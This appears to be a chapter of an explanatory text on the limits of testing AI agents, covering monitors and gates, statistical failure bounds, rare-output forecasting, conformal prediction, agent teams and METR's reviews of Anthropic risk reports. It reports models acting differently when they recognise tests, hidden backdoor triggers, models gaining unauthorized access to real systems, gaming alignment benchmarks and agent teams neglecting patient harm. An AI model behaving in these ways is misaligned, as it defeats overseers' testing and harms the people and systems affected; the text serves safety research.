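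Blocking also changed what the agent did next. Ray compared the results of 389 tasks with and without a gate. The smaller gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate in place. The larger gate stopped 29, and 22 others succeeded only with it in place. He proves that the agent's response to being blocked can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. Two agents can behave identically without a gate and get identical scores from a judge, yet after a blocked action one may stop while the other tries another forbidden action. A developer therefore can't work out how safe the combination is by testing the agent and the monitor separately. A sound rule-based gate doesn't have this problem, because its guarantee holds whatever the agent tries next.

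Developers can use both kinds of monitor together. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines a learned model's estimate of whether a call is acceptable with ordinary code that checks facts, such as the current state of a booking. If a call needs approval from both, the learned model can block more calls but can't let through any that the code rejects. Schneider proved more generally that monitors used together enforce all of their rules. The guarantee then covers what the code checks, and developers have to measure how much the learned monitor reduces other failures.

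## What testing can and cannot establish

Test results can support statistical claims about how often a learned system fails, but these claims are weak for rare failures. Even if a long test finds no failures, the system may still fail often enough to matter once millions of people use it.

### The bound from a test without failures

Suppose a coding assistant completes n test tasks and never deletes a file outside the project folder. Let p be the chance of such a deletion in one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean test becomes, so the developer can reject every p for which this chance is below 5%. The borderline value satisfies

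(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the assistant deletes no outside files in 10,000 test tasks, the developer can be 95% confident that it deletes one in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 tasks. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a test with no deletions would happen less than 5% of the time. For 99.9% confidence, the limit rises to 6.9 in every 10,000.

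If customers send a million tasks a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300 deletions a day. Suppose the developer wants the chance of any deletion in N real tasks to be at most 1%. Then the deletion rate p must be at most about 0.01/N, and showing this takes 300N tests without a deletion, or 300 tests for every real task.

For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of tasks. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours, they must run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

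### Software that lives depend on

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, calculated how long testing can take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). In their example, a system is allowed to fail in at most one of a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this limit runs for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but the systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

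Fixing bugs during the test doesn't help enough. Reliability growth models predict a program's failure rate from how quickly it fell as programmers removed earlier bugs. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyze, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate. The later bugs would show up so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years by itself. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

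*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993, and that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also recognizes that such reliability is difficult to demonstrate by testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". A program may well be more reliable than that, but testers can't confirm it in an acceptable time.

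Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a company can run many copies of a model at once, while a flight controller receives its inputs in real time. If 100,000 copies each complete one short task a minute, three billion tasks take about three weeks. People or software must then judge three billion results, and any judge that fast will miss some failures. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. But the assumptions behind the bound are often a bigger problem for language models than the number of tests.

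### Why the assumptions fail for language models

Software doesn't wear out and fail at random as hardware does. Butler and Finelli attribute the randomness to the environment, which supplies inputs that the program handles either correctly or incorrectly. A language model that picks its tokens at random adds some randomness of its own. The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent, the test inputs are drawn the same way as real ones, and the system doesn't change.

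Test prompts are often not independent. Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios and has a program produce 100 variants of each. If the model treats all variants of a scenario alike, the 10,000 results contain only 100 separate pieces of evidence, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. Failures after release aren't independent either. Every user has the same model, so a prompt that gets around its safeguards for one person will probably work for others.

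Users also adapt to the model. An attacker who finds a prompt that works will keep using it and may publish it, so a prompt that nobody would have typed by chance in a trillion attempts can become common within a day. Ordinary users may give a model harder and riskier jobs once they find it handles easy ones. A beta test with real users gives the developer realistic inputs, but only from the period of the test.

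Strictly speaking, each time developers update a model, the count of clean tests returns to zero, because the earlier tests were run on a different system. An engineer who repairs one module of a conventional program can often show that the rest behaves as before. Further training adjusts weights that the network uses for many tasks, so a change meant to fix one behavior can affect others. Adding a tool or changing the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text) also creates a different system.

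A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently as a result. If it recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves well whenever it does, only about 1,000 of 10,000 clean tests show how it acts when it doesn't recognize a test, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If it recognizes every test, the results give no information about how it acts in real use. An undetectable backdoor has the same effect, since its trigger can be absent from every test.

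METR (2026), an organization that assesses risks from advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, might weaken Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a related difficulty. When companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests.

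A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. So behavior that occurs only when a model believes it is in a test can still do harm.

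The same incidents show that a search can easily miss failures. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found no other case as serious.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

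If test queries and real queries come from the same source, each is equally likely to be the most dangerous. With 1,000 test queries and a million real ones, the chance that the most dangerous query appears only after release is 1,000,000/1,001,000, or 99.9%. Some researchers therefore use a small sample of queries to estimate how bad the worst queries in a much larger sample will be.

Because a model picks tokens at random, a query that it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. For some behaviors they could calculate it from the model's token probabilities, and for others they sampled many replies to the same query.

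Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. A test with 1,000 queries gives estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000), but the developer wants to know Q(100,000) or more. Jones and colleagues use a result from extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. They assume the pattern called Gumbel, which for suitably transformed probabilities gives

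−ln Q(n) = C n^(−k)

for some positive constants C and k. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line, which they fit to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and then extend. The table shows an invented example in which every tenfold increase in n halves −ln Q(n).

| n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% | Test |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% | Forecast |
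| 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% | Forecast |

A developer who looked at one reply to each of the 1,000 test queries would very probably see no failure. But the forecast is that 100,000 real queries will include at least one query that would get a harmful answer more than a quarter of the time.

To test the Gumbel method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The harmful output was a specific sentence, so they could calculate its probability directly. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some errors were much larger. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the error was a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell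 curve to all the test values. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, because they make a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

In a more realistic version, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether some query would succeed more than half the time.

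Another experiment gave a model various jobs and personalities through system prompts, then asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a developer most needs a forecast when no test prompt has made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In those cases the forecasts were off by 14 points and the simpler method by 18, so the forecasts lost much of their advantage.

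All these forecasts assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source. They also depend on just ten values, so an unlucky sample can tilt the line. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but they tested it only up to a thousandfold increase, and a billion queries is a million times more than 1,000. The method would also fail if the risk jumped instead of growing smoothly. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain password. If no test query contains it, every elicitation probability is near zero, and the ten highest can't be used to predict that a query with the password would reach 100%.

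Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a narrower problem with small transformers. They specified exactly how a program generates random prompts and estimated the chance that a given token would be the model's top choice, focusing on tokens too rare for ordinary sampling to find.

One tested approach, importance sampling, searches for prompts that produce the rare token and corrects for how unusual those prompts are. Suppose a certain word appears in one prompt in a million and always triggers the token. A search might generate a set of prompts in which half contain the word. Prompts with the word are then 500,000 times as common as normal, so the method divides their contribution by 500,000. Half the prompts produce the token, so the estimate is ½ ÷ 500,000, or one in a million, which is correct. The other approach runs ordinary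 prompts, records numbers inside the network, fits a probability distribution to them and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare token.

Wu and Hilton compared five methods on eight kinds of prompt. The simplest gave every token the same estimate and had an average error score of 6.5 on one transformer and 6.9 on another. The better of two importance-sampling methods had scores of 2.2 and 3.2, and the better method of fitting a distribution had scores of 3.8 and 4.9. The two importance-sampling methods did well on different prompts, so a developer with a new kind of prompt wouldn't know which to trust. On the first transformer, one had a score of 2.1 on Spanish text and 3.7 on strings of hexadecimal digits, while the other had 4.3 and 2.2.

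A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), reports more serious failures. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering prompt, so its estimate is zero. It also requires the exact probability of each prompt, which nobody knows for real users. Fitting a distribution tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because the numbers inside language models include more extreme values than the fitted distribution allows for. The paper proposes a family of scoring rules for comparing methods across many orders of magnitude, since underestimates hide real failures and overestimates waste auditors' time.

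The same paper describes a way to split a rare event into more common steps. If there are six steps, and each has a one in ten chance of happening once the previous one has, the event has a one in a million chance, and a few hundred samples per step can be enough for a rough estimate. The method requires a score that rises as a prompt gets closer to causing the failure. There is no such score when the failure is triggered by a password, because a prompt with all but one character right may be as harmless as any other.

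### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, gives a guarantee from a sample without assuming anything about the model's accuracy or the shape of the data's distribution. For example, an image classifier can be tested on 99 labeled pictures that it did not see in training. Each picture gets an error score, such as one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold.

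A new picture's score for its correct label is the hundredth score. If the picture comes from the same source as the others, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is at or below the threshold is at least 90%. Nobody knows the correct label, but the software can return every label whose score is at or below the threshold. This list contains the correct label with probability at least 90%. The guarantee still holds if the classifier is poor, but the lists are long.

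The argument relies on exchangeability, which means reordering the examples, including the new one, doesn't change how likely they are. This is slightly weaker than independence, but it still fails when users adapt or inputs shift. A developer could use conformal prediction to set a learned monitor's threshold so that it misses at most 5% of attacks, but this limit holds only for attacks like those in the sample. Extensions of the method can correct for a shift if the developer knows how much the frequency of each kind of input has changed. Randomized smoothing doesn't need exchangeability, because the developer adds the random noise and so knows its distribution.

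The 90% is also an average over all inputs. If nine pictures in ten are easy and have a 95% chance of a correct list, the rest can have only a 45% chance and the average will still be 90%. Guaranteeing very high reliability with this method requires a lot of data. With n examples, the strictest useful threshold is the highest score among them, and the general guarantee is that a new score has at most a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding it. Lowering that bound to one in a billion takes about a billion labeled examples.

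### From one agent to a team

Developers mostly test agents one at a time, but companies increasingly use them in teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which every agent ran on the same model. In each team, a manager divided the job into eight parts, and eight programmers each wrote one part.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the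 goals. The other job, also impossible, was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but include almost no misinformation.

The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams' safety scores were. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught, and for news it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations about 30 times.

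| Claude model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other. So a developer couldn't have predicted the team's behavior from tests of the single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different job.

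In the sepsis job, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. Much of this gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Among runs that matched on all three, the gap was only 4 points. This is a correlation, and the model that read the transcripts already knew how each run had ended. In the news job, these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

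Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Engineers often expect several imperfect checks to be much safer than one. If two checks each miss one failure in a thousand, and their misses are independent, together they miss only one in a million. But Butler and Finelli warned that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low, and experiments with separately written versions of the same program had already cast doubt on that assumption. Agents that run on the same model have even more in common than those versions did.

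The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and to give one programmer the authority to fix any safety problem in any part of the code. This brought teams back to about the level of single agents on the sepsis job, but closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news job. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they deliberately chose jobs with conflicting goals, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work. But the results show that a good record for one agent can't serve as evidence about a team without testing the team.

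### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Developers justify actual releases mainly with arguments that combine many tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses, among other things, whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. It makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. The evidence comes from earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and tests of the models' behavior. The limitations Anthropic lists include evaluation awareness and the possibility that capabilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

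*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in October. It draws only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. The evidence that persuaded them was mainly about what the models could not yet do, and much less about safeguards or alignment training. An advantage of arguing from limited capability is that it doesn't require knowing what a model would try to do. If no available model could carry out a catastrophic plan, the risk is low even if some models are misaligned. But developers have to make the argument again for every stronger model, and it depends on the models not hiding abilities during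 tests.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A good result is informative only if the test would probably have detected a problem. The 3/n bound meets this requirement because a system with a higher failure rate would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. No one can do that calculation for misalignment, because nobody knows how often a misaligned model would pass the tests. Cotra also writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

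Even limits on capability can be hard to establish. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether the models could speed up AI research enough to be dangerous. METR, which had access to extensive unpublished data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

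Some of the evidence METR has relied on became available only after release. When METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, the public had been using the model for several weeks without a major incident. METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without this evidence.
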